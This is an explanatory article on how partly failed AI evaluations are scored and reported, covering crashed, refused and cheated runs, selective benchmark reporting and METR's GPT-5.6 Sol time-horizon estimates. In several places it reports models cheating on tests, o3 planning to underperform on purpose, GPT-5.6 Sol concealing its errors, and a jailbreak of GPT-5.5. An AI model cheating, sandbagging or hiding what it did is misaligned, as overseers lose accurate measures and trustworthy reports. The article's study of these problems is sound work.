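# Honest reporting of partly failed AI evaluations

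## What is a partly failed AI evaluation, and when is a report on it misleading?

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations of large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, follow the same pattern. The tester picks a task, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and collects many examples of it. The system attempts each example and receives a score, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tester then averages the scores. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that many people use to compare systems.

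That figure depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries, and changing it can change a score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for the LLaMA 65B model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The testers had used different harnesses. Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they make to draw out a model's best performance, for example by rewording instructions or allowing more computation. Readers also need a baseline, a comparison score from human experts or another model, to judge whether a score of 10 per cent is good or bad.

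Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models. They also hire or invite outside testers, and research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research publish their own reports. Several governments run institutes that test models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Academics build and run many of the public benchmarks.

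The developer's longest account is usually the system card, also called a model card or model report, which is published with a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A launch post on the company's website presents a few of the results, often as a chart. Leaderboards rank models by score, and journalists work from whatever is available. A developer's wording can be repeated in news coverage. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) recounts that Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 claimed "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks", and that "near-human" then appeared in an Ars Technica headline.

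### When the system fails and when the test fails

Sometimes the test works and the system does badly on part of it. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, describes an AI system that beat six radiologists overall at screening for breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found. This is a mixed result. Another common kind of partial failure is a regression, where a new model does worse than its predecessor on some measure.

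In other cases the test itself fails to measure what it should. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, ten times. Scores were lower than they expected. When they read the logs, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, they found that in some runs the model had refused key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The scoring was based only on whether the model submitted the right answer, so a model that refused a challenge got the same zero as one that couldn't solve it.

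A run is invalid if it does not measure what the tester meant to measure. Whether a refusal makes a run invalid depends on what the tester wants to know. A refusal is valid data in a test of how useful the product is to an ordinary customer, but not in a test of how well the model can hack.

Tests also fail in many other ways, and the faults can raise or lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects documented cases. Some models scored higher because they found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, or the finished solution in a code project's stored history. In some evaluations, faulty tool use accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and one scoring bug led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.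 The reasoning logs of OpenAI's o3 contain a plan to answer physics questions wrongly on purpose because doing too well would bring a penalty. The absence of such a plan proves little, since a model can react to the signs of a test without mentioning them in its logs.

### Which direction flatters

A high score on an ordinary capability benchmark makes the developer look good, but dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help cause serious harm, so a low score is reassuring. Developers' safety policies tie these tests to thresholds, which are capability levels at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action.

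The same fault can therefore make a result look worse or better for the company, depending on how the result is used. The Cybench refusals, for example, would lower the model's score. In an advert aimed at security professionals, a low score would look bad, and the company would have a strong reason to find the cause. In a risk assessment, the same score would look like good news because the model would seem weak at hacking, even though someone who got around the refusals might find it much more capable. Testers check disappointing results most closely, so they are most likely to miss faults that produce the results they wanted.

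A null result can also make a model look safer than it is. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped students and experts with the steps towards a biological weapon, divided into five stages from developing an idea to release. By Chan's account, access to GPT-4 improved the students' performance on three stages and the experts' on all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses and applied a statistical correction that made the significance threshold five times stricter, so that the customary 5 per cent would become 1 per cent for each stage. No effect met the stricter threshold, and OpenAI reported no statistically significant impact. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one task, and that their sum does show a significant effect.

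The correction is standard practice when a study actually tests several hypotheses, so OpenAI had some grounds for using it. But once the data are in, either analysis looks defensible. Preregistration addresses this problem by recording the test plan, the main measure and the meaning of each outcome before anyone sees results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes further by having testers draft and approve the report of results before they gain access to the model.

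### False, missing, or true and misleading

A report can mislead through a false statement, an omitted result, or a true statement with misleading emphasis. False statements seem to be the smallest part of the problem. Chan considers outright fraud rare and thinks specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct.

Omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o reported results on six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, which is a fair but unconfirmed suspicion. If it did, and OpenAI left them out for that reason, this was selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish or emphasize based on how they turned out.

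The same post gives an example of misleading emphasis. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent on MMLU with a prompting method that has the model reason in steps, but compared this with scores that rival models achieved without the method. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8, so the choice of method increased GPT-4o's lead from 0.4 points to 1.9. OpenAI's caption disclosed GPT-4o's method but did not make clear that the other models hadn't used it.

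A summary is flattering if it leaves a more favourable impression than the full results support, even if every sentence in it is true. Medical researchers call wording that has this effect "spin". Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone is not a fault. A workable test is whether someone who read only the summary would make the same decision as someone who read the full results.

In one of Chan's cases, Anthropic used a stale baseline for Claude 3 Opus. It compared the model with figures for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that had scores for both. But Chan, who had used all these models, still thought Claude 3 was slightly better, so a customer who trusted the announcement would have reached roughly the right conclusion.

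Google's announcement of its PaLM model did more harm. PaLM variants scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but were substantially worse at coding and mathematics. Anyone who relied on the headline MMLU score to choose a model for programming would have picked the wrong one, though the score would not have misled someone who wanted factual recall.

So the criterion gives an answer only for a particular decision. Some summaries give too little detail to support that decision. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell explained that a law firm cannot tell from ChatGPT's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam whether to rely on it, without knowing which questions it got wrong. Small distortions matter most near a threshold, where a point or two can determine whether stronger safeguards apply.

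The criterion is useful because it does not depend on motive and also covers summaries that make a model look worse than it is. Its weakness is the word "everything", because outsiders have nothing to compare the summary with if the developer has never published the full results. The summary should then be compared with what the developer knew, which only the developer can do.

### Why reports come out flattering

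Money is the obvious reason. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) write in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks are central to how companies market new models. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Kirgis and colleagues add that scores influence funding and decisions about release and deployment. A company with a fixed launch date also has little time to rerun a broken test, especially one that gave a welcome result.

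Eriksson and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. A score that impresses customers may therefore also bring legal duties, so a developer can have reasons to want one test to look strong and another to look weak. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report on it is selective or unclear, and that developers' stake in a favourable result makes this more likely.

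Much flattering reporting probably needs no such explanation. Burnell and colleagues point to conferences with strict page limits and fast turnaround, and to a research culture that rewards beating the current best score. Most AI papers present a new method and use the results table to show that it works. Companies update their models without announcement, so a rival may not know which version to compare against. Readers also contribute, because officials have little time and ask for a clear takeaway.

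It is also unclear how to report partly failed evaluations properly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance open for comment until March 2026, CAISI described consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Outsiders can seldom tell whether a report is misleading because it was rushed or because someone meant it to be.

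### The call for case-by-case results

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues proposed that researchers publish each success and failure individually. They argued that averages don't show where a system fails, and that researchers rarely release the individual results that would let others find out.

Their main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. An average can conceal such a difference. If a test contained only those two groups, and darker-skinned women made up a quarter of the faces, accuracy would be 90.8 per cent. If they made up a twentieth, the same system would be 97.5 per cent accurate.

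The article recommends that researchers break results down by the features that affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, release every recorded result on every example, and publish information about the examples. As evidence that reporting falls short, it cites a finding that only 4 per cent of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. That finding comes from a 2018 paper, so it was already old when the article appeared.

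The proposal has difficulties, some of which the article concedes. Labelling examples takes work, and small subgroups produce patterns by chance. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, acknowledged in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that new publishing habits would not be enough, because so much AI development happens in industry. The hardest problem is contamination. Once test questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score then means little. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason, which conflicts with the request to publish them. A developer could release scores for each example without the text, but outsiders would learn much less from them.

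Since 2023, tools for sharing individual evaluation results have improved faster than the practice of sharing them. Some leaderboards for AI agents, such as SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs. Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, offers a common format and a public repository covering more than 22,000 models. Contributors can include individual results but don't have to. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces another archive, with over 10.7 million individual responses, but describes such data as rarely shared. The international network's guidance describes summary statistics as insufficient on their own, but recommends only that testers retain full logs, not that they publish them.

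Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 publicly reported results. Of these, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark, their results differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. On the 180 pairs reported by both a developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6 per cent for the outsiders' entries.

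These figures may somewhat overstate how many settings developers leave unreported. Much of the collection comes from automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, so a setting that a developer printed in an appendix could count as missing. The figures also measure whether anyone could repeat a test, not how often developers leave out a bad result.

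## How should crashed, refused and cheated test runs be counted?

Suppose a tester runs a model once on each of 100 tasks. The model solves 60 honestly, fails 25, and passes 5 by cheating. In the other 10 runs, the test software crashes before the model finishes. All four outcomes are common. The tester has to put a single score on a chart, and could calculate it in at least five ways.

| Crashed runs | Cheated passes | Calculation | Score |
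|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Failures | Passes | 65 / 100 | 65% |
| Dropped | Failures | 60 / 90 | 66.7% |
| Dropped | Dropped | 60 / 85 | 70.6% |
| Dropped | Passes | 65 / 90 | 72.2% |

(Counting crashes as failures and dropping the cheated runs gives a sixth score, 63.2 per cent.)

A tester could defend counting such a run as a failure, dropping it, or counting it as a pass, depending on the case. A crash is a failure to a customer who wanted a job done, and it is also fair to count it as one if the model caused it, for instance by filling the machine's memory. If the tester's own server went down, the run gives no information about the model, and dropping it seems right. Someone measuring skill will probably mark a cheated pass as a failure. Another tester might drop it, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. In a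 test of danger, there is a case for counting it as a pass. If a model is told to break into a computer and does so by a route the tester hadn't planned, it has still shown that it can break in.

The 12-point spread is much wider than GPT-4o's 1.9-point lead over Claude 3 Opus in OpenAI's launch post, and the choice of rule can change which model comes out ahead. A second model that solved 63 tasks honestly, failed 37 and never crashed or cheated would score 63 per cent under every rule. It would beat the first model if crashes and cheating both counted as failures, and lose under every other rule in the table.

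Models differ in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for xAI's Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. Rates on ordinary tests may be different, since CheatBench was built to catch cheating. Still, with gaps that large, a comparison between two models could depend on how cheated runs are counted.

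### What the missing runs might have shown

The tester can report a range instead of guessing how the crashed runs would have ended. If cheating counts as failure, the score is between 60 per cent, if all ten crashed runs would have failed, and 70 per cent, if all ten would have passed. If the tester also treats the five cheated tasks as unknown, the top of the range rises to 75 per cent. In general, with *n* runs, *p* passes and *m* missing results, the true score lies between *p/n* and *(p + m)/n*, so the range is as wide as the share of runs that are missing. The range does not include the added uncertainty from the choice of tasks, since a different set of 100 might give a different score.

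Dropping the crashed runs gives a score of 66.7 per cent, which falls within the range. This is equivalent to assuming that the ten crashed runs would have passed at the same rate as the other 90. That's reasonable if crashes are random, but they are often more likely on long, difficult tasks, which take more steps and computing time and so give the software more chances to break.

Dropping crashed and cheated runs can inflate the score if they occur mostly on hard tasks. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard. The model passes 45 easy tasks and fails five. On the hard tasks, it passes 15 honestly, fails 20, crashes on ten and cheats on five. If the tester drops the 15 crashed and cheated runs, the score is 70.6 per cent, but easy tasks now make up 59 per cent of the test, up from 50. The model passed 15 of the 35 hard tasks that ran properly. If it had done equally well on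 the 15 missing ones, it would have solved about 66 of the 100 tasks, so dropping those runs raises the score by about four points.

The tester can correct for this by scoring easy and hard tasks separately and weighting the two scores equally. But this works only if the tasks that crashed were no harder than the other hard tasks, which the tester can't tell from the scores alone.

Rerunning the crashed tasks is usually better than any of these rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the organisation normally makes six independent attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. But the tester has to rerun every crash, because repeating only the disappointing runs will push the score up.

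Rerunning doesn't help much with cheating, since the model may simply cheat again.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. The result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheated runs were counted.

The measure was METR's "time horizon", which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The predicted chance generally falls as tasks get longer, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model spends on them.

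METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the scoring or the expected answer that it wasn't meant to see. Its rate of detected cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard harness, ReAct. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

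| How METR counted the cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours, the top of the middle row's interval, is more than five years.

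The figures are so far apart because dropping the cheated runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If METR made its usual six attempts at each, the model must have cheated on all six. The suite had few long tasks to begin with. Even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more.

For a model this capable, the long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. If they count as failures, the curve crosses within the range of task lengths tested. If they count as successes, the curve stays high to the end of that range, and the crossing point has to be projected far beyond it. If they are missing, the projection rests mainly on shorter tasks, and very different curves fit about equally well. Missing hard tasks caused the same problem in the invented example, but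 there they changed the result by only four percentage points.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, because the result depended too heavily on which runs its staff identified as cheating and how they treated them. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw GPT-5.6 Sol attempt to cheat in 12 per cent of samples in its hacking tests, slightly less than the 15 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. METR also regards its tasks as unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, and even the interval around the 11.3-hour figure extends well past that.

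Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. This figure comes from the strictest rule, so it is the cautious one for a customer buying a coding assistant. But it is the most reassuring of the three for someone asking whether the model is dangerously capable, because it rests on the assumption that the model couldn't have done any of the tasks it cheated on honestly, which the runs don't show.

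METR still had to assess whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, which is for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It concluded that the model did not reach the threshold and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. The time horizon could not support that conclusion, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

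That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than a successful test would have provided. The company whose model was being evaluated supplied the scores. The trend is based on earlier models, so it can't show whether a new model departs from it. METR was open in its post that the conclusion doesn't come from the 11.3 hours.

### OpenAI's summary of the same evaluation

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July 2026, covers METR's work in one paragraph, which is labelled as OpenAI's own summary and links to the full report. The paragraph accurately states that the measurement depends heavily on how testers detect and treat cheating, that the rate of detected cheating was "unusually high", and that METR did not consider the time horizon robust.

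The system card includes none of the three estimates, so someone who reads only the card learns that the measurement was uncertain, but not that the highest estimate was about 24 times the lowest. The phrase "unusually high" is also milder than METR's statement that the rate was the highest for any public model it had tested on that harness.

The two texts also give different grounds for the risk conclusion. METR based it on benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI left out the trend and wrote that METR had considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI". METR did discuss those incident reports, but in a separate passage on the model's behaviour, where it noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed what it had done wrong. OpenAI's paragraph doesn't mention the concealment, although the same card includes a similar finding from AISI.

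OpenAI also says it believes the cheating may reflect better instruction following, together with training meant to make the model more persistent. This is plausible, but it partly recasts a failed measurement as a side effect of improvement, and nothing in METR's post supports or contradicts it.

The disagreement between the three estimates was the main result of the test. It was reasonable to consider leaving the numbers out, since METR itself did not trust them and a figure in a system card could easily reach a headline without its caveats. But the system card could have given all three in one sentence and explained that none was reliable. METR's post gave the numbers with that explanation, even though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

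OpenAI's paragraph gives readers enough information to decide, correctly, not to trust the time horizon. Readers who want to judge how close the model might be to the threshold also need to know how large the uncertainty is, and they have to follow the link to find that.

### When cheating is harder to notice

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that something had obviously gone wrong. The case of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, is less dramatic but perhaps more worrying. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about six after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. OpenAI urges testers to report such corrections. It does not say whether METR counted those runs as failures or dropped them, though METR's standard method is to count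 them as failures.

An estimate of thirteen hours was believable for a new model in spring 2026, and only a reading of the runs showed that it was about double what it should have been. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and agree on any changes to the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Any cheating that the reviewers miss is still counted as a success, so the accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how thorough the search is.

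The human side of the comparison has missing runs too. For most tasks, METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. Many of them would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The analysis is a post on the forum LessWrong by one pseudonymous author, with code written almost entirely by AI, so the exact percentages need checking. The increase makes sense, though, because if the tasks take people longer than METR assumes, a model that can do them has a longer horizon.

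A shortage of long tasks made GPT-5.6 Sol very hard to measure. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. With more long tasks, cheating is less likely to leave no evidence at the top of the range, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a cheated run.

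### The 23 coding problems that would not run

Most missing data has more ordinary causes. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects. When OpenAI (2025) launched its o3 and o4-mini models, it reported results on 477 of the problems, because the other 23 would not run on its systems. The launch post gave the number of problems in the main text and the reason in a footnote.

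If the 23 missing problems all count as failures, the score is multiplied by 477/500, so 70 per cent would become 66.8. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent with 23 problems left out, and would score 52.1 if they counted as failures. If they all counted as passes, the score would be 56.7, a figure OpenAI didn't give. OpenAI also listed the 23 problems, so anyone could check whether they were unusually hard. The launch post for o3 and o4-mini had no such adjusted score.

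*SWE-bench Verified*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an evaluation that left out 16 problems because they did not run reliably on Epoch's systems. In theory, this could change a score by up to 3.2 points, but the real effect is probably small. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run elsewhere, so the problems were not all too hard for them. When Epoch removed the same problems from another group's results for GPT-5 Mini, the score fell from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

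Comparisons between companies are a little less reliable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Anthropic later repaired the faulty problems and ran all 500. A lead of one or two points between models tested on different sets may mean nothing, even without the faults that auditors have since found in the benchmark.

OpenAI also used two rules in its o3 and o4-mini post. It dropped the coding problems that would not run. For tests in which the models could browse the web, however, it used another model to look for pages that gave away the answer, and counted attempts involving such pages as wrong. In the invented example, the same combination gives 66.7 per cent. The choice is sensible, because the broken problems were not the models' fault, but it is disclosed only in the footnotes.

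On a dangerous-capability test, the cautious assumption is that missing runs would have succeeded. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 on only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, because of trouble with its infrastructure. The six missing challenges account for 15 percentage points of the full score. Counting them as failures would make the model look safer, so a careful tester would consider the result if the model had solved all six. That result would not have changed the classification here, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High risk for hacking, the level below Critical.

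### Refusals as missing data

Scoring software can record a refusal as an ordinary failure, as it did in the Cybench runs. In another invented test, a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 45 of the other 60. Its score is 45 per cent if the tester counts refusals as failures, and 75 per cent if the tester drops them. If the tester treats the refused tasks as unknown, the model's true ability lies anywhere between 45 and 85 per cent. A report that the model "failed 55 per cent of hacking tasks" would be accurate, but 40 of those 55 failures were refusals.

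The 75 per cent figure is not a safe estimate either, because models tend to refuse the requests that look most harmful, so the remaining tasks are not a fair sample. The refused tasks might be harder on average, in which case 75 per cent is too high, or they might be easy tasks that sound alarming, in which case it is too low.

The 45 per cent figure is a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts did this with GPT-5.5, using a single method that made it give forbidden hacking help on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

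Testers can avoid much of the problem by using a version of the model that refuses less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version that METR calls "railfree", apparently with some safeguards removed. If no such version is available, the report should at least give the number of refusals so that readers can work out the range. Partial refusals need more care. A model may do most of a task and then decline the last step, or give deliberately vague help, and testers can find these cases only by reading the logs.

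### Two summaries of the same 100 runs

Here is how a developer might summarise the invented data from the start of this section, with the crashes and the cheating all on hard tasks:

> The model passed 72 per cent of completed runs. We excluded runs that ended early because of technical problems.

And here is another summary of the same data:

> We ran 100 tasks. The model solved 60, failed 25 and passed five by cheating. The other ten runs crashed. All the crashes and cheating occurred on hard tasks. We decided before the test to count both as failures, so the score is 60 per cent. If every crashed run had passed, the score would be 70 per cent. If we had dropped the crashes and accepted the cheated passes, it would be 72 per cent.

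Every sentence in both summaries is true, but the first is flattering because it includes five undisclosed cheated passes in the 72 per cent and leaves out how many runs are missing and which tasks they came from. Readers can't calculate any of the other scores from it. The second summary gives the counts, so a reader who disagrees with the tester's rule can apply a different one.

The headline number matters less. A summary that led with 72 per cent and then gave all the counts would be honest, if a little optimistic. A summary that gave only 60 per cent could mislead badly if the tasks were hacking attempts, because a low score would then be reassuring. Preregistering the counting rule helps in both cases.

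## How can selection inflate a capability score without a false number?

A counting rule changes the score for one set of runs, but developers usually have many sets to choose from. Before a launch, they test several versions of a model on dozens of benchmarks, often with more than one harness, then decide which results to announce and which competing models to include for comparison. Even if every number they publish is correct, the announcement can make the model look more capable than it is by leaving out weaker results.

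A company can easily make its model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models from different companies are tested on the same ten benchmarks, each will come out ahead on about five by luck. Each company could then publish only its wins and truthfully say that its model won every test it reported.

Recent launch posts report more results than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, has a table of 40 results, some of them unfavourable. Astra came last of the four models with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and fourth of six on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But the introduction calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and names three benchmarks, on which it scored between 98 and 100 per cent.

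Thirteen of the 40 rows have no score for any other company's model, so readers can't tell whether Astra leads on them. Some of the gaps have a good reason. OpenAI left two of Anthropic's Claude models out of three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that companies often report different tests, or the same test with different settings, which leaves little head-to-head evidence.

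### Picking the best of ten equal versions

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, and each would answer 60 per cent of questions correctly in the long run. Each version takes its own test of 200 questions. Luck will spread the scores around 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the top-scoring version is therefore about 60 + 1.54 × 3.5, or just over 65 per cent. The company publishes the score that version really got. If the same version took another 200 questions, its expected score would be 60 per cent.

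| Versions tested | Expected best score, 200 questions each | Expected best score, 2,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| 27 | 66.9% | 62.2% |

Trying more versions helps less and less, and longer tests leave less luck to pick from.

The gain also shrinks if all ten versions take the same questions, as they normally would. Part of the luck is then in the questions, and an easy set raises all ten scores together. Only luck that differs between versions contributes to the gain. If every pair of versions has scores with correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 5.3 points to 2.7, and there would be no gain if all ten versions gave identical answers.

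Outsiders rarely know the correlation. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it in a family of closely related models. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the individual answers, but 0.46 when they used the score a leaderboard would rank by, an equal-weight average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark had only 1,319 maths problems and accounted for 91 per cent of the random variation in the average. In the example above, a correlation of 0.90 would leave a gain of 1.7 points, and 0.46 would leave 3.9.

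Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically convincing, under each assumed correlation between versions. They estimate that 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Of these, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even without selection, so ordinary noise is enough to make the ranking of those models unreliable. Selection is a real problem for the other three leads, one of which would lose its support if the company had tried just three versions.

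### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

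"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, it identifies 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta's total is 43 if the site's separate leaderboard for images is included.

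These counts don't show how much the companies gained, because the private scores are unpublished. Singh and colleagues therefore submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, and a summary box gives about 100 points from ten.

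LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had picked the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. This objection is serious because the expected gain is directly proportional to the spread. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the Elo scale it uses, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6 per cent of votes, compared with 50 per cent for evenly matched models and about 64 per cent for a model with a 100-point lead.

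LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point difference was only noise. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is the reason that picking the best of several scores inflates the result. Here the noise put four models between two copies of the same one.

A better argument is that the Arena keeps collecting votes after a model is released. These new votes played no part in choosing the model, so they gradually correct a score that was high by luck. A fixed benchmark has no such correction. But a launch gets most of its publicity in the first days, when the early votes still count for most. LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, so a company that tested exactly ten would avoid the mark.

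LMArena also argues that helping companies find their best model is good. Versions do differ in quality, so the winner of a private contest is probably better than average as well as luckier. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply, in which LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for released models. He argued that people could learn from the unpublished scores how well a company was doing.

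The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as a privilege of a few preferred companies, while LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and any provider can take part. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check their claims about unfair treatment carefully, but the basic statistical effect doesn't depend on who reports it, and LMArena disputes only its size.

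### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena. The model in second place was a different version, tuned for conversation, which Meta had labelled experimental and did not release. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when it was tested on the same leaderboard.

Luck among equally good versions could hardly explain a fall of 30 places, so the experimental version almost certainly did please voters more. Its score was real, but anyone who downloaded Maverick because of it got a different model. Meta's "experimental" label was accurate but didn't help much, because readers had no reason to think it meant a model they couldn't get.

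Some critics went further and accused Meta of training its models on the test questions, which the company denied. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, discussed the launch in Heikkilä's Financial Times interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him admitting that the results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores.

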